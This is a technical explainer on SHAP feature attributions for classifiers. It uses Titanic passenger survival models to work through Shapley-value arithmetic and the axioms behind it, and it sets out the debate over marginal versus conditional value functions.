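# SHAP values for classifiers: what they say about sex, age and fare in models of Titanic survival

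## What is a SHAP value, and what is in the Titanic data?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It divides a single prediction among the model's inputs by giving each input a number, its SHAP value. These numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. The method is best suited to tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a fact about it. Many tutorials demonstrate it on the passengers of the *Titanic*, the ocean liner that sank on April 15, 1912, killing about 1,500 people. The models in these tutorials use a few facts about a passenger, such as sex, age and fare, to estimate the probability that the passenger survived.

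### One passenger's prediction

The online tutorial *Examining interactions between features with SHAP interactions* uses a model that predicts Titanic survival from four inputs, which data scientists call features: sex, ticket class, age, and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. For a 22-year-old man in third class with one sibling or spouse aboard, the model outputs a survival probability of 13.5%. It is a classifier because it outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of outcomes, here "survived" and "died". In this report, "survival model" means a yes-or-no classifier like this one, not the time-to-event analysis that statisticians call survival modelling.

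The SHAP explanation of the man's 13.5% is a short sum:

| Item | His value | Amount (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −0.586 |
| Sex | male | −0.954 |
| Ticket class | third | −0.458 |
| Age | 22 | −0.195 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 1 | +0.337 |
| Model output | | −1.856 |

The amounts are in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. This man's odds of survival are 0.135/0.865, or about 0.156, so his log-odds are about −1.86. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds x back into a probability, and for x = −1.86 it gives 0.135. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean less than an even chance.

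The log-odds scale comes from the way the model works. The tutorial uses XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees, to grow 100 decision trees one after another, so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model's output is the sum of one number from each tree. That sum could easily fall outside the range from 0 to 1, where probabilities have to stay, but log-odds can take any value. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the −0.954 for sex multiplies the man's odds by 0.39, and the +0.337 for the relative aboard multiplies them by 1.40.

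The sum starts from the base value, which is the model's average output and serves as its prediction for a passenger about whom nothing is known. Here it is −0.586 in log-odds, or a probability of about 36%. In the data, 38% of passengers survived. The two percentages differ partly because averaging log-odds and then converting the result to a probability gives a different number from averaging probabilities.

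Being male lowered this man's prediction about twice as much as travelling third class did. His age lowered it a little further, and having a relative aboard partly offset these reductions. These values are specific to him. Another man in the same table can have a different SHAP value for sex, because the trees combine features and being male affects the prediction more in some combinations than in others.

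The author trained the model on all 891 passengers in the data, with no test set. It classifies 89.0% of them correctly, but it was fitted to these passengers, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. The sum in the table still holds, because SHAP values account for a model's output whether or not that output is accurate.

### The Kaggle passenger table

The 891 rows come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Its Titanic competition splits 1,309 passengers into two files. *General Data Attributes Assessment* describes one file with 891 rows and 12 columns, and another with 418 rows and no survival column, since competitors have to predict survival. Most tutorial models therefore use the first file, the Kaggle passenger table, which contains 342 survivors and 549 dead.

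The twelve columns are an identification number, survival (0 or 1), ticket class, name, sex, age, the number of siblings or spouses aboard (SibSp), the number of parents or children aboard (Parch), ticket number, fare, cabin and port of embarkation. *Titanic*, a description of the table from the software library openschema, explains some of them. Ticket class is a proxy for socio-economic status, which the table does not record. Ages below one year are fractions, and estimated ages end in .5. SibSp includes stepbrothers and stepsisters but not fiancés. Since a wife and a brother both count as 1, we can't tell what kind of relative the +0.337 in the example reflects.

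The 22-year-old's values match the first row of the table, which is for Owen Harris Braund. He died, as the classifier predicted.

Silva (2017), in *Titanic*, counted 177 missing ages, 687 missing cabins and 2 missing ports in a copy of the table. Most analysts drop the cabin column because of these gaps, but age is too useful to drop, so they fill in the missing values with a guess. In the data behind the example, that guess is 28, the median age, according to *Kaggle Titanic survival*, the companion page on data preparation. The page also adds a column to mark the filled-in ages, but the four-feature model does not use it. Braund's age was recorded, but the model treats the one passenger in five with no recorded age as 28. SHAP values for an age of 28 therefore cover both these passengers and those who were 28.

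Survival differed enormously by sex and ticket class. These are Silva's counts:

| Ticket class | Women who survived | Men who survived | All who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 of 94 (97%) | 45 of 122 (37%) | 136 of 216 (63%) |
| Second | 70 of 76 (92%) | 17 of 108 (16%) | 87 of 184 (47%) |
| Third | 72 of 144 (50%) | 47 of 347 (14%) | 119 of 491 (24%) |
| All | 233 of 314 (74%) | 109 of 577 (19%) | 342 of 891 (38%) |

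Women survived at higher rates than men in every class, by 60 percentage points in first class, 76 in second and 36 in third. Women's survival rate fell most between second and third class, and men's between first and second. A model that fits these figures well cannot subtract one fixed amount for being male and another for travelling third class, which is why SHAP values for the same feature value vary from passenger to passenger. Sex accounts for little of the difference between the classes. The correlation between ticket class and survival is −0.34, and Silva found that it is still −0.32 after allowing for sex.

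Of the 347 men in third class, 13.5% survived, and the model gives Braund the same chance of survival. The model also uses his age and family, so its output may differ for other men in third class.

Age had a weaker connection with survival. Among the 714 passengers whose age is recorded, 40 of the 69 children aged twelve or under survived (58%), compared with 250 of the other 645 (39%). Children's survival also varied with ticket class. All 17 in second class survived, but only 20 of the 48 in third class did.

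Several other tables go by the name "Titanic", and some include the crew. R Documentation's *Survival of passengers on the Titanic* describes one that comes with R, a programming language for statistics. It covers 2,201 people and derives from the British Board of Trade's investigation of the sinking, though the primary sources do not fully agree on how many people were on board or how many died. It has only four variables: class (with the crew as a fourth class), sex, child or adult, and survival. It therefore lacks fares and ages in years. *Titanic Passenger Survival Data Set* (Hendricks, 2015) also points out that it is a table of totals, whereas the Kaggle files hold individual passengers. In the raw counts that Dawson, a mathematician, supplied for a 1995 article, 212 of the 885 crew members survived, as did 711 of all 2,201 people (32%).

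RDocumentation's *Passengers and Crew on the RMS Titanic Data* describes a larger table that lists 1,317 passengers and 890 crew members individually, 2,207 people in total, with their ages and fares. Its compilers set the crew's fares to 0, so in a model trained on this table, a fare of 0 mostly means the person was a crew member. The table described in R Documentation's *titanic3* omits the crew and lists 1,309 passengers, the same number as in Kaggle's two files combined.

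The choice of table affects every SHAP value. Average survival is 38% in the Kaggle table and 32% among the 2,201, so the same passenger's contributions are added to a different base value in models trained on each table. SHAP values from tutorials that use different tables are not comparable, even when the feature names are the same.

### Where the method comes from

SHAP values are named after Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who worked on game theory. In a 1953 paper, he asked how to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. His answer, now called the Shapley value, gives each player the average amount that player adds on joining the group, taken over all the orders in which the players could join.

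More than half a century passed before this idea was used to explain single predictions. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits this step to two computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They treated a case's feature values as the players, who together earn the difference between the classifier's prediction for that case and the prediction expected with no feature known. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and measured how far the prediction moved, which goes wrong when two features carry the same information. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both seem irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this error by looking at every combination of known and hidden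 features.

Their paper opens with a *Titanic* passenger, an adult woman in third class. The average chance of survival in their data was 32%, which fits the table that includes the crew. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent of each other, put her chance at 67%. Being female accounted for all of the increase, while third class lowered her chance and being an adult lowered it slightly. A neural network gave her a lower chance because third class counted against her much more. She survived. The two explanations differ because the models do, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko made clear that the method shows what a model has learned, whether or not it is correct. When they let a model overfit data that contained only noise, the explanation showed patterns that did not exist.

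The obstacle was computing time, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional feature. The two researchers therefore estimated the values from random samples. This took seconds on small tables, but explaining one prediction of one of their models took more than an hour on a medical data set with 279 features.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, of the University of Washington, introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In a short earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they had set out to extend the Ljubljana method. In the 2017 paper they showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, a starting value plus one amount per feature. One of the six, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. They then proved that only one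 explanation of this form meets three conditions they considered desirable, and that its amounts are Shapley values. One condition is that the starting value and the amounts add up exactly to the model's output, as they do for Braund.

Shapley-based explanations existed before 2017, but according to *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), they came into wide use only with the 2017 paper. *$\phi$-Table* (2025), a paper on summarising SHAP values, attributes the method's influence on tabular data to the fast algorithms for tree-based models that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all additive attribution methods rest on modelling choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that studies should report those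 choices along with their results.

The size of SHAP's lead over rival methods is harder to establish. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for papers that use explainable AI to learn about nature or society. Of the 56 papers it confirmed by hand, 39 used SHAP. But "SHAP" was one of the search terms and no rival method was, so the true share is probably lower.

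## How is a Shapley value worked out by hand?

With only two features, a Shapley value takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier uses only sex and ticket class, and its output is the survival rate of all passengers in the Kaggle table with the same sex and class. For a woman in third class, the output is 72/144, or 0.500. The average output over all 891 passengers is 0.384, which is the base value. The SHAP values of her sex and class must therefore add up to the difference, 0.116. These values are in probability, whereas Braund's were in log-odds.

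### A woman in third class

In game theory, the Shapley value is calculated from what each possible group of players could earn. Here the players are two features, sex and class, so there are four groups, called coalitions: neither feature, sex alone, class alone, and both. The value function, v, gives the model's expected output when only the features in the coalition are known. Two of the four values are already known, since v(neither) is the base value, 0.384, and v(both) is the woman's prediction, 0.500.

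The other two depend on what happens to the unknown feature. The marginal value function fills it in from background data, in this case the 891 passengers themselves. To get v(female), treat every passenger as a woman, leave each one in his or her own class, and average the model's outputs. The model gives women 0.968 in first class, 0.921 in second and 0.500 in third, so:

v(female) = (216 × 0.968 + 184 × 0.921 + 491 × 0.500) / 891 = 0.700

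To get v(third class), move every passenger to third class and leave their sex as it was:

v(third class) = (314 × 0.500 + 577 × 0.135) / 891 = 0.264

The 0.700 is lower than women's actual survival rate of 74% because women travelled third class less often than passengers as a whole. Other ways of treating an unknown feature would give different numbers.

The calculation now adds the features one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. There are two possible orders (the amounts are rounded after subtracting, so the last digit can be off by one):

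| Order | Sex | Ticket class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex first, then class | +0.317 | −0.200 | +0.116 |
| Class first, then sex | +0.236 | −0.120 | +0.116 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.276 | −0.160 | +0.116 |

In the top row, learning that she is a woman raises the expected output from 0.384 to 0.700, and learning her class then lowers it to 0.500. In the next row, learning her class first lowers it from 0.384 to 0.264, and learning her sex then raises it to 0.500. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of the changes it makes in the two rows. Being a woman raises her prediction by about 28 percentage points and travelling third class lowers it by 16, so 0.384 + 0.276 − 0.160 = 0.500.

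Class counts for more when sex comes first because third class made a much larger difference to women than to men. If the model just added one amount for sex and another for class, both orders would give the same numbers and averaging would be unnecessary.

### The two forms of the formula

The general formula does the same for any number of features, n. Write φ(i) for the Shapley value of feature i. For a given order, let P be the set of features that come before i. Then

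φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P and i) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i, meaning the change in expected output when i becomes known on top of the features in P.

The other form runs over coalitions instead of orders:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is any coalition that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in it.

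Averaging over orders gives the same value as the weighted sum over coalitions, as Sarpong and Commey show in their survey with a counting argument. The marginal contribution of i depends on which features come before it, but not on their order. The s members of S can be arranged in s! ways ahead of i, and the remaining n − s − 1 features in (n − s − 1)! ways behind it. So s! (n − s − 1)! of the n! orders have exactly the members of S ahead of i, and i makes the same contribution in each. Grouping these orders gives S the weight s! (n − s − 1)!/n!, which is its weight in the sum over coalitions.

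With two features, both weights are 1/2, as in the woman's table. With three, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 in each of the two cases where it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last. The coalition form needs fewer calculations, since seven features, for example, have 5,040 orders but only 128 coalitions.

### Why a single order is not enough

The two orders gave the third-class woman similar results, with the same signs. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, describe a passenger for whom they conflict. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on sex, age and ticket class. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a survival probability of 0.964. They explained this prediction with LIME, with SHAP, and with an earlier method called Break Down, which adds the features in one chosen order:

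| Method | Age (2) | Sex (male) | Ticket class (second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down, order sex–class–age | +0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Break Down, order sex–age–class | +0.27 | −0.19 | +0.48 |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| LIME | −0.16 | +0.41 | −0.03 |

If class comes before age, second class counts slightly against the boy, because only his sex and class have been included so far and few men in second class survived. His age then adds 81 percentage points. If age comes first, it adds only 27 points, because many small children in third class died. Second class then adds 48 points, becoming his biggest advantage. Both orders use the same model and passenger, and both add up to 0.964.

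SHAP averages over all six orders instead of choosing between the two published ones. Age comes last in two of the six orders and contributes +0.81 in both, because the order of sex and class before it makes no difference. Age comes directly after sex in one order, where it contributes +0.27. For the average to be +0.41, the other three orders must average about +0.19. This calculation assumes that the SHAP software and Break Down treat unknown features in the same way.

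All three signs in the LIME row are the reverse of SHAP's. Gosiewska and Biecek treat this as a real disagreement about whether a feature helped or hurt, but a simpler explanation may be that the LIME figures are slopes. Their data code men as 0 and women as 1, and higher class numbers mean cheaper tickets. If so, +0.41 means that the output rises from male to female, −0.16 that it falls with age, and −0.03 that it falls from first class to third, all of which fits the passenger data. Either way, LIME's numbers give only relative importance and do not add up to the prediction, so they are not directly comparable with the other rows.

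Averaging over orders can also hide how much a feature's contribution varies from one order to another. The chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a random forest's prediction for an invented passenger, Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72. Across 25 random orders of the model's seven features, his age always raised the prediction and being male always lowered it. Fare and class raised it in some orders and lowered it in others. Their SHAP values were only +0.014 and +0.025, and the chapter advises caution in interpreting them separately. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest showing this spread next to the average so that readers can see how much the order matters.

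Gosiewska and Biecek also propose reporting some pairs of features jointly, in a method called iBreakDown. For the two-year-old, age and class together then receive +0.535, which leaves only about +0.02 for being male. SHAP's version of this idea is called interaction values. To see how often interactions matter, Gosiewska and Biecek explained 5,600 predictions from four kinds of model on 28 data sets. Their text says that about 71% of the explanations contain an interaction, but the counts in their tables come to about 36%. The share was about half for random forests and 15% for boosted trees with a single split each, which cannot contain interactions. They attribute these false detections to correlations in the data.

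### The axioms

Averaging over every order sounds like a reasonable compromise, but Shapley had a stronger argument for it. He listed properties that a fair division should have, called axioms, and proved that only one rule has them all. For features and a model's prediction, the axioms are:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is the prediction minus the base value.
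- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same value.
- **Dummy.** A feature that changes nothing in any coalition receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof that these axioms allow only one answer, and the third-class woman's prediction shows how it works. Any value function can be written as a sum of simple games, each of which adds a fixed amount only when every feature in one particular coalition is known. Hers is the sum of three games. The first adds +0.317 when sex is known, the second adds −0.120 when class is known, and the third adds −0.081 when both are. Class contributes nothing to the first game, so it gets zero by the dummy axiom, and sex gets the whole +0.317 by efficiency. In the same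 way, class gets the whole −0.120 from the second game. The two features are interchangeable in the third, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets half of −0.081. By additivity, sex gets 0.317 − 0.040 = 0.276 in total and class gets −0.120 − 0.040 = −0.160, the same as averaging over the two orders.

Every one of the four axioms is needed. Without it, a different rule becomes possible, and the woman's explanation changes:

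| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other three | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | +0.276 | −0.160 |
| Efficiency | How far the output falls when the feature is left out | +0.236 | −0.200 |
| Symmetry | Always add sex before class | +0.317 | −0.200 |
| Dummy | Equal shares for all features | +0.058 | +0.058 |
| Additivity | Equal shares for all features except dummies | +0.058 | +0.058 |

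Leaving out one feature at a time, as earlier methods did, gives the woman two amounts that add up to 0.036 instead of 0.116. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight. It equals the Shapley value when there are two features, but with three or more its amounts need not add up to the prediction. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many explanation methods, efficiency separates the Shapley value from these alternatives, but whether to require efficiency may depend on the use.

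The reason for averaging over orders is symmetry. Contributions computed in one fixed order already add up to the prediction, are zero for features that do nothing, and satisfy additivity, but they depend on where each feature comes in the order.

### What the theorem leaves open

Shapley's theorem applies to a game, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) stresses that whoever explains a model has to define that game first. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) describes the values for a single model as "far from unique". Once the features and the value function are chosen, the theorem determines every Shapley value, but it does not show whether those choices were good.

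The value function is the most important of these choices. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. If 0 replaces any unknown input, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If the replacement is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results satisfy all four axioms, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

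Shapley values also depend on whether the model's output is in log-odds or probability. In log-odds, the third-class woman's sex gets +1.48 and her class −1.05, so the value for sex is 1.4 times as large in magnitude as the value for class, compared with 1.7 times in probability.

SHAP values also depend on which columns count as features. If the model's table has a second column that repeats sex exactly, and the value function lets either column stand in for the other, class comes before any sex column in a third of the orders instead of half. Its contribution once sex is known therefore gets a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, so its SHAP value changes even though the model's predictions do not. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and point out that if one of two matching columns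 is a sensitive attribute, two audits of the same model could reach different figures depending on whether they include both.

### Is additivity a reasonable demand?

Kumar and colleagues also object to the axioms themselves, especially additivity. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom make sense for features as they do for players. Additivity is about the sum of two games, which they consider "not especially meaningful". They cite a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient". If convenience is its only justification, the rule in the last row of the table above is just as legitimate, and the uniqueness theorem is a weaker argument for SHAP than it appears. Kumar and colleagues admit that this rule would be useless for a model that just adds up its features, because every feature that matters would get the same amount.

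Defenders of the method can answer that adding games does mean something for many models. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of its trees, so its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) uses this property to work out the values for a forest one tree at a time. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives another answer, for games in which the payoff is how well a model fits the data. In these games, additivity means that a feature's score on two pooled data sets is the sum of its scores on each.

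The other answer is that additivity is not needed. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition called strong monotonicity. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) restates the theorem. Strong monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contributions to all coalitions stay the same or fall, the player's payment must not rise. Lundberg and Lee built on this result in 2017 and called the condition consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its SHAP value should not go down. Because this condition is about models, people can judge whether they want it without any interest in adding games together. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also lists additivity as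 a further property of the Shapley value, not as an axiom.

The woman's example shows that strong monotonicity can replace additivity. Third class lowers her expected output in both orders. Every feature gets zero in a game where no feature has any effect, so by strong monotonicity a feature whose contributions are all negative cannot get more than zero. That rules out the +0.058 for class in the last row of the table.

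Lundberg and Lee go too far, however, in describing symmetry as redundant in their setting. A rule that always adds sex before class gives values that sum to the prediction, assigns nothing to missing features, and satisfies consistency, yet it is not the Shapley value. Young's version is the reliable one because it keeps symmetry.

Young's theorem preserves the argument for uniqueness, but it doesn't answer a further objection from Kumar and colleagues, which is about the values themselves. Their example is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the complete coalition has a nonzero value, and the Shapley value divides the prediction equally among the features. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one input is a hundred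 times larger than the other. The example is artificial, but the same thing happens on a small scale to the third-class woman, whose joint amount of −0.081 is split equally between sex and class, though nothing in the passenger data supports that particular split.

*Feature Importance* (2023), which examines Shapley values from a statistical point of view, raises a similar doubt about why the importances of interacting features should add up at all. *Explaining by Removing*, by contrast, argues that of the methods it compares, the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation, because it divides up the whole prediction and accounts for how each feature behaves in every combination.

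The dispute is partly about what SHAP values should be used for. They divide a prediction among features, which is different from measuring how the prediction would change if a feature changed. Changing the third-class woman's class to first would raise the model's output from 0.500 to 0.968, a change of 0.468. Changing her sex to male would lower it to 0.135, a change of 0.365. By that measure class matters more than sex for her, but sex has the larger SHAP value in magnitude, at +0.276 compared with −0.160 for class.

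## What does it mean for a model not to know a feature?

The two-feature classifier has an output for a woman in third class, but none for a woman whose class is unknown. The v(female) in the Shapley formula therefore has no value until someone defines "unknown". Leaving the class blank doesn't solve this, even in models that accept blanks, such as XGBoost. These models learn how to treat a blank from passengers with incomplete records, so it means "not recorded" rather than "could be anything".

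Sarpong and Commey describe three definitions that recur in the literature: the fixed-baseline, marginal and conditional value functions. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the passenger whose prediction is being explained, S is the coalition of known features, x_S is the passenger's values for those features, and "rest" stands for all other features.

### One reference passenger or all of them

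The fixed-baseline function takes every unknown value from a single reference case, b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Suppose the reference is a man in first class, for whom the model outputs 0.369. v(female) is the output for a first-class woman, 0.968, and v(third class) is the output for a third-class man, 0.135. Averaging over the two orders gives the third-class woman +0.482 for sex and −0.351 for class. These add up to 0.131, the gap between her 0.500 and his 0.369. If the reference is a man in third class, her class gets 0, because the two passengers share it.

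The marginal function, which produced the third-class woman's values so far, uses all N rows of the background data in turn:

v(S) = (1/N) × Σ f(x_S, z_rest), summed over the background rows z

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, call the result "all baseline Shapley", because it is the average of the fixed-baseline values over every possible reference passenger. With two features there are only six kinds of reference passenger, so the average is easy to check:

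| Reference passenger | Number | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, first class | 122 | +0.482 | −0.351 |
| Man, second class | 108 | +0.564 | −0.222 |
| Man, third class | 347 | +0.365 | 0 |
| Woman, first class | 94 | 0 | −0.468 |
| Woman, second class | 76 | 0 | −0.421 |
| Woman, third class | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 891 | | +0.276 | −0.160 |

The +0.276 for sex therefore combines comparisons with men, where sex makes a large difference, and comparisons with other women, where it makes none.

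### Only passengers who match

The conditional function does not build new passengers by swapping values. It averages the model's output over real cases that match the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here E stands for the average, and the condition after the bar limits it to cases that share the passenger's values on S. For the third-class woman, v(female) is the average output over the 314 women, 0.742, and v(third class) is the average over the 491 third-class passengers, 0.242. The marginal function gave 0.700 and 0.264. The two orders now look like this:

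| Order | Sex | Ticket class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex first, then class | +0.358 | −0.242 | +0.116 |
| Class first, then sex | +0.258 | −0.141 | +0.116 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.308 | −0.192 | +0.116 |

Sex has gained about three percentage points and class has lost as many, although the model and the passenger are the same. This happens because women and men were distributed differently across the classes. Of the women, 30% were in first class, compared with 24% of all passengers, so knowing that a passenger is a woman makes a better ticket more likely. The conditional function credits that evidence to sex. Women also made up 29% of third class but 35% of all passengers in the table, so a third-class ticket makes it more likely that its holder is a man, and the conditional function lowers the value for class accordingly. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two functions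 agree only when the features are independent.

Papers disagree about which of the two functions SHAP uses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats the marginal function as the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for it, while Mase and colleagues cite the same paper for the conditional function. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, but to compute it they assume that the features are independent, which makes it equal to the marginal average. The software settings are a better guide than the paper. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast method for tree models, use the marginal function by default and also offer a "path-dependent" shortcut.

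### Cohort Shapley

The conditional averages were easy to find because hundreds of passengers share the woman's sex or her class, but columns with many distinct values cause trouble. Suppose the table's identification number counts as a feature, although the model never reads it. Nobody else has the woman's number, so once it is known, she is the only matching passenger and the expected output becomes 0.500. Her SHAP values are then +0.162 for sex, −0.0875 for class and +0.041 for the identification number. The value for sex has fallen by almost half from +0.308, mostly because the number sometimes comes before sex in the ordering, and then sex adds nothing. Exact ages and fares cause a milder version of the same problem.

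Mase and colleagues deal with this by loosening the match. In their method, cohort Shapley, each feature has a rule that decides which other people are similar to the person in question. For a feature like sex the rule can be an exact match, and for a number like age it can be a maximum distance. The cohort for a coalition S contains everyone who is similar on all the features in S. Its value is

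v(S) = (average prediction over the cohort for S) − (average prediction over everyone),

and the Shapley formula then applies as usual. The cohort always includes the person in question, so it is never empty. When every rule is an exact match, cohort Shapley is the same as the conditional calculation above, in which the woman's cohorts held 314, 491 and 144 passengers.

They tried the method on 1,045 *Titanic* passengers with complete records, using a logistic regression that predicts survival from class, sex, age, the two family counts and fare. Sex was the most important feature overall, followed by class and fare. Among passengers ranked in the middle by predicted survival, they noticed a cluster with negative values for sex and positive values for class, many of them men who were not in third class.

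These results depend on the similarity rules. Mase and colleagues count two fares as similar if they differ by less than a tenth of the range of fares. The highest fare was about £512, so an £8 ticket and a £50 ticket fall in the same cohort, and most of the distinction between cheap and expensive tickets disappears. They acknowledge that having to choose such a rule can be a burden as well as an advantage.

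Cohort Shapley can also work without a model, by averaging recorded outcomes instead of predictions. This makes no difference for the third-class woman, because the classifier's outputs are themselves survival rates. Either way, v(female) is 74%, the share of women who survived.

### A fare the model never reads

Real fares varied within each class. But suppose the table lists a single, distinct fare for each class, and the model uses sex and class without using fare.

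Under the marginal function, swapping in other passengers' fares doesn't change the model's output, so the fare contributes nothing to any coalition. Its SHAP value is 0, and the woman's values stay at +0.276 for sex and −0.160 for class.

Under the conditional function, knowing the fare is as good as knowing the class. The expected output is 0.242 when the fare, the class or both are known without her sex, and 0.500 when her sex is known along with either of them. Class contributes −0.141 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and −0.242 when it comes directly after sex, which happens in a sixth. In all other orders the fare is already known and class adds nothing. Its value is therefore

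(1/3) × (−0.141) + (1/6) × (−0.242) = −0.0875,

and by symmetry the fare gets −0.0875 too. Sex contributes +0.358 in the third of the orders where it comes first and +0.258 in the rest, which gives +0.291.

A column that the model never uses now has the same SHAP value as the one it does use. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. The table below adds two other models. One uses fare but not class. The other uses both and outputs 0 whenever they do not match, which never happens for a real passenger. For each of the 891 passengers, all three models make the same prediction.

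| Model | Value function | Sex | Ticket class | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads class, ignores fare | Marginal | +0.276 | −0.160 | 0 |
| Reads fare, ignores class | Marginal | +0.276 | 0 | −0.160 |
| Outputs 0 if class and fare do not match | Marginal | +0.232 | −0.058 | −0.058 |
| Any of the three | Conditional | +0.291 | −0.0875 | −0.0875 |

The marginal values show which columns each model uses, so they differ when one model uses class and another uses the fare. The conditional values show what each column tells us about the prediction for a real passenger, so they are the same for models that agree on every real passenger. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen and colleagues describe the marginal approach as true to the model and the conditional approach as true to the data, and conclude that the choice between them depends on the application.

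### The case for each side

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum made the main argument for the marginal function in 2020. They distinguish a fact about the world from the value a program receives as input. Changing the class cell from "first" to "third" leaves the fare cell as it was, even though a passenger who really changed class would have paid a different price. An explanation of the program should therefore vary one input and leave the others alone, as the marginal function does. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* cites this interpretation as the reason much recent work on methods has adopted the marginal function.

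Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi objected in the same year that conditional values can credit a feature that the model does not use. Crediting the copied fare breaks the rule that a feature the model ignores should get zero. Many readers assume that Shapley's dummy axiom guarantees this rule, but the axiom still holds here because knowing the fare changes the conditional average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the rule holds in general for the marginal function, but for the conditional function only if the features are independent. Even without a copied column, if a classifier predicted survival from class alone, conditional values would give the third-class woman +0.015 for her sex, because women held better tickets on average.

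Other researchers object that the marginal function evaluates the model on cases that cannot exist. They include Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland, who extended SHAP to dependent features, and Christopher Frye and colleagues, who argued that explanations should stay on the "data manifold", the region where real cases lie. Mase and colleagues mention medical examples of impossible cases, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. The training data contains nothing like them, so the model's outputs there are arbitrary. The third model in the table above is an extreme example. Its strange rule affects no passenger, yet it cuts the marginal value of class from −0.160 to −0.058.

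Mase and colleagues also show the problem in a trained model, an XGBoost regression on house prices in 506 Boston districts. The model predicted 28.38 (in thousands of dollars) for one district and 13.43 for a baseline made of the average values. The fixed-baseline method ranked the crime rate as the most important feature, but cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. They traced the difference to one synthetic district that combined the real district's values with average ones. The model predicted only 14.17 for this combination, which resembles no district in the data. They believe this unreliable prediction inflated the importance of crime.

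The same example shows a drawback of the conditional approach. The model hardly uses the share of land zoned for large lots, and the fixed-baseline method gives it a value of zero. Cohort Shapley ranks it among the three most important features, because districts with large lots have fewer poor residents, and the model does use the share of poor residents.

In defense of the conditional function, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that trained models tend to use every available feature a little, so the guarantee of a zero for unused features rarely matters in practice. It matters more for a small tree model, which may well ignore a column entirely. Another argument for the conditional function is stability. If class and fare carry the same information, a training run may pick between them by chance, and the marginal values then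 depend on which one it picked, as the first two rows of the table show. Cohort Shapley always gives identical columns equal values.

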